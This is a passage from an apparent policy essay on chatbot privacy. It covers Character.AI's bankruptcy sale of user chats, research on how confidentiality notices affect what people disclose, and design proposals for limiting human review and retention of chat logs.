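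On 16 November Character.AI signed a contract with Smirks and Pangs, a firm created three days earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that its privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent, and it did not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules afterwards. The company wanted to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

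By late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C., had opposed the sale. They objected that the buyer wouldn't have to honour the existing privacy policies, that users couldn't delete their data before the transfer, and that nothing prevented a resale. They also said the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026).

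Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the new owner will run the platform and users will keep their characters and chat histories, so this is not a sale "to a data buyer". Accounts and data belonging to users under 18 will not transfer. The court plans to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the final terms may be stricter than those of the November contract.

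The company has a reasonable point, because deleting everything would have upset many users by removing a character they had talked to for a year. Excluding minors also addresses part of the states' objection. But the company has to know who is a minor, and a 15-year-old who registered as 19 may have her chats transferred with the adults'. A buyer could also run the platform without unrestricted use of the archive, for example by promising not to resell the chats.

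When a therapist retires or dies, another clinician who takes over the files also owes the clients confidentiality. Character.AI's users have to rely on whatever protections the judge writes into the court order.

### Whether people stop confiding

Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had hidden from her therapist. A trained person reading those messages might have helped save her life. But she might not have written them if she had known somebody was reading.

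In a 1997 trial, Ford and colleagues played 562 Californian high-school students a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor didn't mention confidentiality, 53% said they would go back to him. This rose to 62% when he promised confidentiality and explained its limits, and to 72% when he promised it without exceptions. Explaining the limits put some students off, but it was still better than not mentioning confidentiality. The appointment was imaginary, though, and a student with a real secret might react more strongly.

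A duty to warn could increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Edwards (2014) compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Violent patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided treating them. Nobody observed either, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, so the estimate is a reason for caution more than a settled finding.

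Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to a virtual interviewer on a screen, and told some that it was automatic and others that a person was controlling it. Those who thought it was automatic were less afraid to reveal things about themselves and showed more sadness. People may therefore tell a chatbot some things only because they believe nobody else is there, which isn't always true. There seems to be no trial of what users do when a chat service tells them plainly about its human reviewers. A company could run one by varying the notice that new users see.

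### Designs that ease the conflict

Like a therapist in a first session, a chat service could tell a user in two sentences, before she writes anything personal, who may read her chats and what would prompt them to. Some users would then hold back. But in Ford's trial, explaining the limits honestly worked better than saying nothing, and a user who learns about the reviewers from a newspaper may not come back.

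Companies can also separate reading chats for signs of danger from reading them to improve the product. Someone judging whether a user is suicidal needs to see the user's exact words quickly. Someone improving the model could use chats from volunteers, or summaries such as Clio's. OpenAI's training setting partly does this, because users can refuse to let staff read their chats to improve its models, while safety checks continue. The setting would protect more people if it were off by default.

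A reviewer doesn't need to know who the user is to decide whether a message is alarming. The software could hide the user's name and reveal it only when a second reviewer agrees that somebody has to act. OpenAI already logs each time its staff open a user's chats, so it could also show the user that log, waiting if telling them immediately might endanger somebody.

Software can do more of the reading. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI designed to detect misuse while shielding sensitive conversations. Detecting distress is a different task, and a person would still have to judge the serious cases before anyone called the police.

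Storing chats for less time would limit what a court, a thief or a buyer could obtain. But in the divorce case, if the service deleted chats after 30 days, nobody could later check whether the woman's opinion of her husband had started with the chatbot. She could keep the history on her own device instead, although her husband might find it there.

A company that keeps chats can promise in its terms that any buyer must accept the same limits on them, and that users will have a month to delete their data before a transfer. It should make these promises while solvent, because creditors in a bankruptcy have reason to resist anything that lowers the price.
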